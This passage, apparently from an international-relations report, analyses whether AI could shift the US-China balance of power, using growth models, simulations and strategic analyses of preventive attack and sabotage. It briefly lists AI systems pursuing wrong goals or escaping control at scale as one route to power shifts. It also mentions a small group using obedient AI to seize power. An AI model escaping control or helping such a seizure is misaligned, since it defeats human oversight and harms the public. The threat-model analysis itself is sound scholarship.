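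In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth renewed the case for American primacy. They accepted that the United States had become less dominant over the previous two decades, but still placed it well above China and far above everyone else. They called this a shift from total to partial unipolarity. In 2024 Jennifer Lind compared China with earlier great powers and concluded that it qualifies as a second pole. Her comparison is hard to dismiss, because even Monteiro grants that China's economy is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy ever was. If the Soviet Union was a pole, the case against counting China as one has to rest on something other than output, such as technology or military reach. In 2026 Monteiro and colleagues took a middle position, describing a declining unipolar order that China may push towards two or more poles.

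If Lind is right, peace between the great powers has already outlasted unipolarity by some years, which favours the nuclear explanation. But if Brooks and Wohlforth are right that unipolarity has not ended, the test is incomplete and the dangerous period may still be ahead.

### Ukraine and the limits of the claim

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Neither attack was a war between great powers by any definition in this literature, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and far fewer resources than Russia. Wohlforth had also written in 1999 that his argument "applies with less force" to conflicts between a second-tier state and a weaker one without close ties to the leading state. Ukraine had American military aid and training, but no American promise to defend it.

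His prediction about American enmity has held up less well. Russia's leaders knew that invading Ukraine would turn the United States against them, and they invaded anyway. They probably expected a short war and a weak response, as in 2014. They could tell from the clear gap in power that they could not defeat the United States, but not how much Washington would do for Ukraine. The 2014 attack on Crimea is the harder case for defenders of the theory, because both Monteiro and Wohlforth still considered the world unipolar at the time.

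Monteiro's theory is also incomplete. He wrote that it predicts Russian opposition to NATO expansion, because a leading state that changes the arrangements in a nuclear power's region gives that power a reason to arm. Layne likewise thought the prospect of Ukrainian membership had spurred the seizure of Crimea. But Ukraine had no date for joining NATO in 2022, and Vladimir Putin had argued in public that Ukrainians and Russians were one people. Monteiro's theory leaves out that motive because it assumes that states seek mainly to survive.

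The American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest evidence that nuclear weapons matter separately from the size of the power gap. The United States was far stronger than Russia in conventional forces and total resources. President Biden still ruled out sending troops to fight, refused to enforce a no-fly zone, and said that direct combat between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. He sent weapons and intelligence instead. Russia has not invaded the NATO countries through which the weapons pass. Either nuclear weapons or the power gap could explain this, because those countries have both American nuclear protection and a much larger combined economy than Russia's.

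## Growth data and models: whether AI closes the gap or widens it

Layne's case that unipolarity has ended rested partly on China's price-adjusted output, and in 2026 the size of the American lead still depends on which prices one uses. At present growth rates, the ratio of Chinese to American output changes slowly. Some researchers expect AI to make economies grow many times faster. If they are right, that ratio could change within a few years, in either direction.

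### The two economies in 2026

At market exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects American output of 32.64 trillion dollars in 2026 and Chinese output of 21.55 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That gives China 66 percent of American output, well below the 80 percent at which parity begins. At purchasing-power prices, the IMF estimates Chinese output at 44.6 trillion dollars, about 37 percent more than American output, according to VnEconomy's *20 nền kinh tế lớn nhất thế giới*.

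Neither figure falls inside the parity band. At market prices the leading state is still clearly ahead, while at purchasing-power prices the transition is already over. China drew level on the second measure in 2014, and if the ratio rose at a steady pace from then to 2026, it passed 120 percent in about 2021. On that measure, the two countries have gone, without fighting, through the whole period that power transition theorists consider dangerous.

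Beckley thinks that total output, at either set of prices, overstates the power of populous countries, because they must spend much of it on feeding, policing and governing their own people. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he proposed GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough measure of the resources left over. If China has *r* times America's output and *n* times its population, its score relative to America's is *r*²/*n*. The last two rows of the table use this formula, with China's population at about 4.1 times America's.

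| Measure, 2026 | China as a share of the United States | Position relative to the 80–120 band |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market prices | 66% | Below |
| GDP at purchasing-power prices | 137% | Above |
| Beckley's net measure, market prices | 11% | Far below |
| Beckley's net measure, purchasing-power prices | 46% | Below |

By Beckley's formula, China would enter the band only when its total output reached about 1.8 times America's. Under the same formula, a country that lost a tenth of its people but kept the same output would gain 11 percent in power. The formula may be a fair measure of how much a government has to spare in peacetime, but it is a strange way to judge which country would outlast the other in a long war.

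DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* argues that purchasing-power figures are generally far more useful for comparing economic power, but their usefulness depends on what a government is buying. China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers at Chinese prices, but it pays world prices for oil and foreign chips. An AI programme involves both kinds of spending, because the buildings, electricity and engineers are local and many of the chips are imported. In its October 2026 outlook, summarised in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF found that China and the United States together account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment.

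The market figure also moves for reasons that have little to do with strength. China's output at market prices rose from 41 percent of America's in 2010 to 71 percent in 2020, then fell to 64 percent in 2025. China's economy grew faster than America's after inflation throughout those years. The ratio fell mainly because prices rose much faster in the United States and the exchange rate did not adjust to compensate. A scholar who dated parity by market prices could therefore conclude that a challenger had begun to fall behind while its real output was still gaining on the leader's.

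### How long catching up takes

If two economies grow at constant rates, the time a challenger needs to reach a target share of the leading state's output is

*T* = ln(*R*/*r*) / (*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>L</sub>),

where *r* is its present share, *R* is the target, and *g*<sub>C</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of the challenger and the leading state. From a share of 65 percent, a challenger that grows 2 percentage points faster reaches 80 percent in about 10 years. One that grows 20 points faster gets there in about one year. Crossing the band from 80 to 120 percent takes 20 years in the first case and two in the second.

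The IMF's October forecasts, reported in dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions*, put US growth at 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, and China's at 4.5 percent in 2026 and 4.0 percent in 2027. If this gap of about 2 points lasted and the exchange rate kept pace with prices, China would enter the parity band at market prices in about 2036, overtake the United States in about 2047 and leave the band in about 2056.

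Small changes in the growth difference alter these dates greatly. Organski expected countries' growth to slow as they matured, and the IMF's forecasts for China already show growth slowing. If the 2-point difference shrinks by a tenth of a point each year, it disappears after twenty years, when China has about 81 percent of American output. The ratio then stays near the bottom of the band indefinitely. This is worse than a quick overtaking if parity itself is the danger, but safer according to the bargaining models.

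Only the difference between the growth rates matters in the formula, so a technology that added 10 points to growth in both countries would not change the timetable. One that multiplied both rates by ten would widen a 2-point difference to 20 points and produce a very fast power transition, with China entering the band after about a year and leaving it after about three. If AI instead raised American growth to 22 percent and left Chinese growth at 4, China's share would halve in less than four years, restoring the kind of American preponderance that Wohlforth describes.

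### When bigger economies grow faster

The catch-up formula assumes that each country's growth rate stays constant. Tom Davidson drops that assumption in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He considers a world with AGI, by which he means AI that can automate physical as well as cognitive work. At present a country can invest its output in machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could expand its labour supply too, because robots and computers would do the work. Output could then be spent on more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy grew.

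Davidson represents this superexponential growth with a simple equation. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, then

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which gives *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*).

The larger country grows faster from the start, and the difference increases. If the leading state starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 3 percent, and its rival starts with an output of 0.65, the equation produces the following figures.

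| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.65 | 2.0% | 65% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.3% | 0.81 | 2.4% | 57% |
| 20 | 2.50 | 7.5% | 1.07 | 3.2% | 43% |
| 30 | 10.00 | 30.0% | 1.57 | 4.7% | 16% |

By year 30 the rival's economy has more than doubled, but it has still become a minor power. The equation gives the leader infinite output shortly after year 33, so it can only describe growth until land, energy or some other limit takes over. Davidson does not need it to hold forever. He thinks one country would have to double its output every couple of years to end up with the vast majority of the world's, and he finds it plausible that technology could eventually let output double within weeks.

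Growth today does not follow this pattern. India's economy is much smaller than that of the United States, and the IMF expects it to grow three times as fast in 2026, at 7 percent. Small economies can catch up by copying methods that larger ones have already developed. Davidson's claim is about growth after AGI, so present data are not evidence for or against it.

The equation also does not determine which country is larger. At purchasing-power prices, China's output starts at 1.37 times America's, and the same calculation puts it at three times America's after twenty years. The comparison should use the output each country can turn into chips, robots and power stations, which neither of the usual GDP figures measures well.

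### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Davidson's first objection concerns trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and a country outside the bloc competes against its combined output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone else traded, the other three-quarters would grow faster. A country or bloc can be sure of outgrowing the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

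Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50 percent of world output if it led in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is about a quarter, and eight times that is 200 percent, so the comparison makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73 percent share. Even then the precedent is weak, because Britain started from a very small share and never came near half of world output. Davidson's other route is easier to believe, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

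Davidson next considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. If each economy shrinks in the same proportion, the leader keeps its share of the total and can still pull away afterwards. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms and avoid the loss.

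How much this would hurt depends on how fast the economy is already growing. Under Davidson's equation, an economy whose output suddenly falls to a third needs 2/*g* years to recover, where *g* is its growth rate before the fall. At 3 percent growth the recovery takes 67 years, which no government would accept. At 30 percent it takes almost seven years, and if output doubled every week, it would take about three weeks. A break in trade would therefore be irrational at the start of the process. It would do little harm at the end, but by then the leader may not need it.

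The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology diffuses, so others can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its answers, and a country that buys a robot can take it apart.

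Diffusion might increase after AGI. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make their largest profits by selling advice abroad, and competition among them would let the Germans keep much of the gain. The new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making these sales, which would greatly reduce American output.

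A small addition to Davidson's equation shows how diffusion and growth compete. Suppose that each year the rival closes a fixed fraction *c* of the gap by copying, with the gap measured as ln(1/*r*). Its share then stays constant when

*g*(1 − *r*) = *c* ln(1/*r*),

where *g* is the leader's growth rate. With *r* at 0.65 and *c* at 15 percent, the two sides balance when the leader grows by about 18 percent a year. Below that, the rival catches up even though the leader benefits from its size. Above it, the leader pulls away. Whether a superexponential economy leaves its rivals behind thus depends on whether growth passes a threshold set by the speed of copying, and nobody knows what that speed will be after AGI.

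The last objection Davidson considers is that forming one bloc would set a precedent for forming another. If 51 of 100 equal partners could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone might foresee this and refuse to join the first bloc. He gives this objection little weight because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single government could stop its own provinces from breaking away.

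He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely such effort is a group of democracies extending the existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. Unless someone deliberately widens the gap, he expects a good deal of diffusion.

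### A simulated race between two blocs

Davidson reasons with one equation and a list of objections. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) combines growth and diffusion in one model and runs it thousands of times with different assumptions. In the model, a leading economic bloc competes with a follower, and AI can replace human labour completely, so a bloc's effective workforce is its people plus its AI systems.

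The model follows three gaps between the blocs, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely each uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the chips and data centres each has available. Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, they change as follows:

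d*x*/d*t* = *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* + *ρx* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h* + *μy*

Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative value means that the gap closes, which for technology happens through copying. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is −0.14, for instance, half of the technology gap disappears in five years. The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI leads to wider use (*ρ*). A shortage of hardware slows deployment (*τ*), and a bloc with a higher income, *y*, can buy more hardware (*μ*).

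In Sytsma's model, a lead can grow without limit in three ways. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is above zero, better AI helps to build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, and the gap always widens. AI researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Without one, a lead can still grow if use and improvement reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh copying, which happens when *βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is short, the corresponding condition is *βμ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*), and the leader stays ahead by spending its higher income on chips that the follower cannot afford.

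Divergence can be very slow. If the technology gap closes by 15 percent a year and the deployment gap by 20 percent, while *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, the flywheel condition holds, but the gap doubles only about every 26 years. A challenger's leaders would hardly notice such a slow trend among the ordinary ups and downs of growth.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drawing the other values at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21 percent of the runs. In 2,024 runs, just over half, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of these runs. The hardware advantage drove the result in 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel drove it in two.

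The remaining runs, about 28 percent of the total, count as divergent but did not produce a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average about 1.3 times the follower's, which puts the follower at about 77 percent of the leader's income, just under the parity band. Sytsma classifies these runs as a leader pulling away, but a power transition theorist would see two great powers close to equality, which is the dangerous case in that theory. About half of his simulated worlds contain no gap wide enough to resemble Wohlforth's unipolarity, and almost all the others contain one far wider than any in history.

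The length of the head start had little effect on whether the blocs diverged, but it did affect how far apart they ended up. When capital moved quickly to wherever AI made it most productive, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

### What the simulations assume

These percentages depend mostly on how Sytsma chose *λ*<sub>x</sub>. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs assume self-improving AI from the start. Splitting the runs by this assumption makes the results clearer. The first row of the table gives the average number of runs expected from a random draw, so the figures below it are also approximate.

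| | Without self-improving AI | With self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Runs in which the blocs converged | About 840 | None |
| Runs with a hundredfold gap | 82 | 1,942 |
| Share with a hundredfold gap | 5% | 78% |

If Sytsma had set the upper limit at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of the runs would have included self-improvement, and the share that converged would have doubled to about 42 percent. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how likely a hundredfold gap is, but they show that such a gap nearly always requires, over 20 years, AI that improves itself faster than rivals can copy it.

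The top of the range, a *λ*<sub>x</sub> of 0.50, is an extreme assumption. At that value, a 10 percent lead in technology, left to itself, becomes threefold in five years and passes a hundredfold in eight. Sytsma derives the figure from estimates by Eth and Davidson that progress in AI software now equals a doubling of computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could speed this up three to six times. He assumes a fourfold speed-up, that half of software progress counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others copy it. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, *λ*<sub>x</sub> would be about 0.10.

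So the simulations depend on how fast AI diffuses, which Davidson is uncertain about. Sytsma bases his central estimate of how fast a technology gap closes on the usual assumption that research loses 15 percent of its value each year. That figure comes from ordinary industrial research. AI might diffuse faster, because software is easy to copy, or more slowly, if companies and governments guard it.

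Sytsma acknowledges that his values for *β* and *ρ*, both drawn from between 0 and 1, have no empirical basis. Their product exceeds the strongest braking effect in his ranges about 65 percent of the time, so the flywheel condition usually holds unless hardware runs short. He also keeps all these rates constant however wide the gap becomes. He notes that if copying became easier as the follower fell further behind, as it did for Japan and China in the twentieth century, the gap would eventually stop widening, but only once it was very large.

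His blocs also resemble the United States and China only loosely. In the model, the leader's only initial advantage is its head start in AI. The United States, the real leader in AI, has about one and a half times China's output at market prices but less than three-quarters of China's output at purchasing-power prices. The model has no allies, no third countries and no wars. Sytsma describes the results as a picture of the pressures on both sides under idealised conditions, not as forecasts.

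He also tested what could be done once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. One package restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its investment in hardware. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI and in 12 percent of those with it. Measures that only limited the spread of the leader's AI to other markets did much less. A country with a fifth of its rival's income probably could not impose the stronger package unless it controlled some material or component the rival could not replace. A follower that understood this would want to act while the gap was still small.

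### Inventing AI and using it

Davidson and Sytsma both start from a lead in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that leads in invention have mattered less than people think. Technologies such as electricity and computers improve work in almost every industry, but only after firms reorganise and workers learn new skills, which takes decades. In his account, the state that gains the most power is the one that spreads such a technology most widely at home, even if another state invented it.

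Ding's main case is the United States overtaking Britain. Germany led in several science-based industries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable-parts manufacturing across its economy, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to American firms using computers more widely.

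Davidson uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of technology between countries, which helps the follower, while Ding uses it to mean the spread of technology within a country, which helps whichever state does it better. In Sytsma's terms, Ding expects the deployment gap to matter more than the technology gap. The two processes can favor different countries. If Chinese firms could copy American models but were slow to use them, copying would not close the gap in output. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. But American models could also be the best in the world while Chinese factories made better use of slightly worse ones.

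The gap in invention, at least, is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the abilities of AI models, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Sytsma's shorter head starts are about this long. If adoption takes decades, as Ding thinks, a seven-month lead is trivial.

The gap in ability between two countries can grow even if the follower's lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles every six months, a country seven months behind has a little under half the leader's level. If automated research made progress four times faster, so that it doubled every six weeks, the same lag would leave the follower with 4 percent. To keep the same fraction of the leader's level, the follower would have to shorten its lag in proportion to the leader's acceleration. A stable lag in years when people did most of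 the research is therefore not good evidence against the self-improving case.

### What AI has done to growth so far

Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic about current AI, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that it would raise productivity by less than 1 percent in total over ten years. He based this figure on the share of tasks AI could affect and how much it would save on each.

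The disagreement is largely about the tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose AI took over half of all work at no cost and every freed worker moved to the other half. Output would double once, and growth would then return to its old rate. If AI took over nine-tenths of all work, output would rise tenfold, or about 12 percent a year over twenty years, before growth slowed again. Growth that keeps accelerating requires machines that can do nearly everything, including building more machines. Davidson assumes this, and so does Sytsma in his main model, although Sytsma finds that a decisive lead is still possible when AI only partly replaces human labour. Acemoglu estimated the effect of much less capable systems, so his figure and Davidson's scenario could both be right about different decades.

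The boom is already visible in investment. By January 2026, American spending on information technology as a share of output had reached its highest level since 2001, according to IMF officials quoted in ECNS's *IMF upgrades China's growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). In October the IMF's economists credited the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, The Korea Times reports. But spending on data centres raises output in the year it occurs, whether or not the data centres ever make anyone more productive. The loop Davidson describes depends on those productivity gains.

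The IMF treated that second effect as a possibility in its January outlook. It estimated that AI's productivity gains, if they appeared, would raise world output by about 0.3 percent, while a moderate fall in the value of technology companies, together with tighter credit, could lower world growth by about 0.4 percent. A 0.3 percent gain is far too small to affect the balance between the leading states. Even if the United States received all of it, about 380 billion dollars, China's output at market prices would fall only from 66 to 65 percent of US output.

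The IMF's growth forecasts have also moved very little. In January it expected the United States to grow by 2.4 percent in 2026 and China by 4.5 percent. In October, after nine months in which AI improved quickly, its forecasts were 2.3 and 4.5 percent. An oil shock could have hidden a benefit from AI, and annual growth figures would be slow to show one. But so far there is no visible change from AI in the 2-point difference on which the ordinary catch-up calculation depends.

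The boom seems to be concentrating growth in fewer countries. By October, 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of the world's growth, compared with 54 in April. The IMF said growth was shifting between countries according to how much the energy shock hurt them and how much demand for AI helped them. The United States and China are both benefiting, so for now AI is more likely to be widening the gap between them and everyone else than the gap between the two. That would make the world more bipolar, which matters for the argument about unipolarity even if the ratio between the top two stays the same.

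### AI and the three components of power

Power transition theorists have only recently begun to fit AI into their theory. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August with the American Political Science Association, argues that the theory suits the subject because it already explains power by population, economic productivity and political capacity. Since AI changes all three sources of power, the paper argues, scholars should stop treating it as one more weapon or industry. The argument is conceptual and had not been peer reviewed when it was posted. In *National Power After AI*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to alter how countries create power and why they want it in the longer run. Analysts often assume that AI will simply make aircraft, firms and whole countries some 10 percent better, so that whoever adopts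 it first and most widely wins.

AI could change the role of population most. Kugler and Tammen's forecast that China would overtake the United States rested on its larger population, which would matter much less if AI could do people's work. In an invented example, the United States has 340 million people, China has 1,400 million, and each runs AI systems that do the work of 5 billion more. China's effective workforce is then only 1.2 times America's. If China has enough hardware to do the work of only 1 billion, its effective workforce falls to 45 percent of America's. The forecast would then depend on chips and electricity, which a government can take years to build up but lose access to within weeks.

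Sytsma's technology and deployment gaps describe the productivity component of power. Political capacity enters his model less explicitly, through the share of income a bloc spends on hardware. He varies this share from 0.3 percent of GDP, about what the world now spends on cloud computing, to 10 percent, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. A government that could direct a tenth of its country's output into data centres could offset much of a technological disadvantage. If Sytsma's range is realistic, political capacity, which Kugler and Tammen left out of their forecasts, could now matter as much to the outcome as growth rates.

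## Would states fight over an expected AI lead: strategic analyses

Sytsma's simulations show how far apart two blocs might end up, but not whether the government falling behind would accept the gap. No state has yet gone to war over a lead in advanced AI, so analysts of that question reason from older theories of war and imagined scenarios. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls his method in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) "informed speculation". He considers what the United States and China might do if AGI were close or already here, without predicting whether it will arrive.

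Most of these analysts use "AGI" to mean AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Davidson's definition also requires it to automate physical work, so AGI as the others define it would not necessarily produce the explosive growth he describes. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people.

### Catching up, pulling away and not knowing

A challenger could use AI to catch up with the leading state. For example, Chinese firms might adopt AI in factories faster than American firms do, until China's output reached the parity band on every measure. Power transition theory covers this case without changes, because it applies regardless of the source of a challenger's growth. The risk of war would depend on whether the challenger was dissatisfied.

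The leading state could instead use AI to pull away, leaving its rival afraid of permanent inferiority. The two states would then move away from parity, so a power transition theorist would expect the danger of war to fall, and Wohlforth would expect a more secure peace. Neither argument covers the period when the weaker state can still fight but expects that it soon won't be able to. The weaker state is then the declining one, and it faces the commitment problem because the leading state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its AI later. The usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if both are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers.

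In the bargaining model, with the numbers from the earlier table, a state that has a 40 percent chance of winning now and expects only 10 percent next period would go to war. A state whose chance is already below about 20 percent would not, even if it expected to have no chance later, because it has too little to gain by force. A very wide gap therefore protects the leading state, as Wohlforth argued, but a rival that is still fairly close has a motive to attack while the gap is opening.

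The two governments might also not know who was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Both governments could then expect to win, which is Fearon's private-information route to war. Parity theory offers little guidance here because it assumes a known ratio of power. It properly addresses only one of the three cases, that of a challenger catching up.

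Analysts disagree about whether speed would reduce this uncertainty or increase it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know it is coming but cannot judge their rivals' progress. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and visibly. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

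Kreps's argument requires governments to see one another's test results and use of computing power. She concedes that a state could lose out if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own. A faster race would also shift power faster, which the bargaining models treat as a cause of war in itself. A faster race might therefore shorten the period of confusion but give the loser a stronger reason to attack.

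### When a preventive attack would make sense

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the prospect of AGI might tempt a government into preventive war. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out four main variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well different ways of stopping the rival would work, what these would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research.

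The speed and duration of the shift matter as well as its size. According to the final version, an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these would come quickly and that the first state to get AGI would keep its lead. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state that is behind may think it has time to catch up. A seven-month lead, Epoch AI's estimate for American models, would frighten a rival only if the leading state could turn it into an advantage the rival could not copy.

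Certainty and the time left both affect how large the shift looks to a government deciding whether to attack. Suppose two states are equally strong, and one fears that its rival's AI will leave it with no chance of winning next period. With the same numbers as before, it should attack only if it thinks the probability of that is above about 32 percent. If it could wait for better evidence and still attack in time, the threshold would be higher. A government that expects a breakthrough within weeks cannot wait, so it could end up attacking on weak evidence.

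Whether an attack would work depends on how quickly the rival could recover. Missiles can destroy data centres and power stations, but the engineers' knowledge and copies of the trained models may survive. An attack looks more promising if progress depends on a few very large sites. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would also make an attack more expensive.

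The greatest danger in fighting over an expected AI lead would be nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something as apparently harmless as training software. But they say either might still take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

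Burdette and Demelash's last variable is what the attacker expects its rival to do later. A state has little reason to strike if it expects a stronger rival to leave it alone, and much more if it expects an attack or demands it could not accept. This differs from dissatisfaction in Organski's sense, because a government could be content with the international order and still fear what a rival with AGI would do to it.

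They judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The variables suggest this is because a state that already has AGI knows what AGI is worth and may have better means of attack, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a guess against an opponent that may be about to become stronger. If they are right, the leading state is the most likely attacker, which fits Monteiro's and Layne's fears about an unrestrained leading state. But in the closest historical parallel, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

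### From AGI to power

A lead in AI is not yet a lead in power. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, more cheaply than by other methods, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
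2. influence over the information that people around the world see
3. new military capabilities
4. AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control on a large scale
5. political effects that follow from the other changes

Power transition theory mainly concerns the growth mechanism. A large loss of control could weaken the state that built AGI first, and political upheaval could reduce its government's ability to direct what its people produce. Sytsma's model assumes that a lead in AI raises the leader's income, so it leaves out these ways of losing power.

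Stokes also divides the approach to AGI into four phases. The table combines these phases with the arguments above about who would have a reason to attack.

| Phase | State with a reason to attack | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Either | Each may misjudge how close the other is |
| One state is close to AGI | The other | Its last chance to prevent a monopoly |
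| One state has AGI | The one that has it | Its last chance to keep a monopoly |
| Both states have AGI | The one that is gaining less from it | A further shift in power, if one puts AGI to better use |

He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe the moment AGI arrives. A government that could not tell them apart would not know whether it was too early or too late to attack.

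Theft could be an alternative to war. A state that can copy its rival's technology within months has less reason to destroy it, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and also rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it.

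### Threatening sabotage, or promising restraint

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten sabotage if a rival tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their account, every government would expect its rivals to disable such a project, so none would attempt one.

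Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly drastic measures that states could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders could then tamper with training data or chip factories, and hackers could quietly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. In dire circumstances, states might turn to open hostilities or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that nobody can currently defend data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

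They give two reasons for sabotage. A rival that controls a superintelligence could threaten other states' survival, and so could a rival that loses control of one. A state afraid of a runaway AI might sabotage a friendly country's project as readily as a rival's, regardless of who was ahead. Theories of parity do not cover that motive.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. A state might also race faster, hoping to reach superintelligence before its rival acted. Mazarr adds that the prospect of mutual destruction kept the peace during the Cold War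 because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first.

His point about hundreds of targets weakens the threat of bombing more than the threat of tampering by insiders and hackers. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. Sabotage also has to be visible to deter, but a government that openly admits to it invites retaliation. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes the opposite problem, that a victim that cannot prove who attacked it cannot credibly threaten to punish the attacker.

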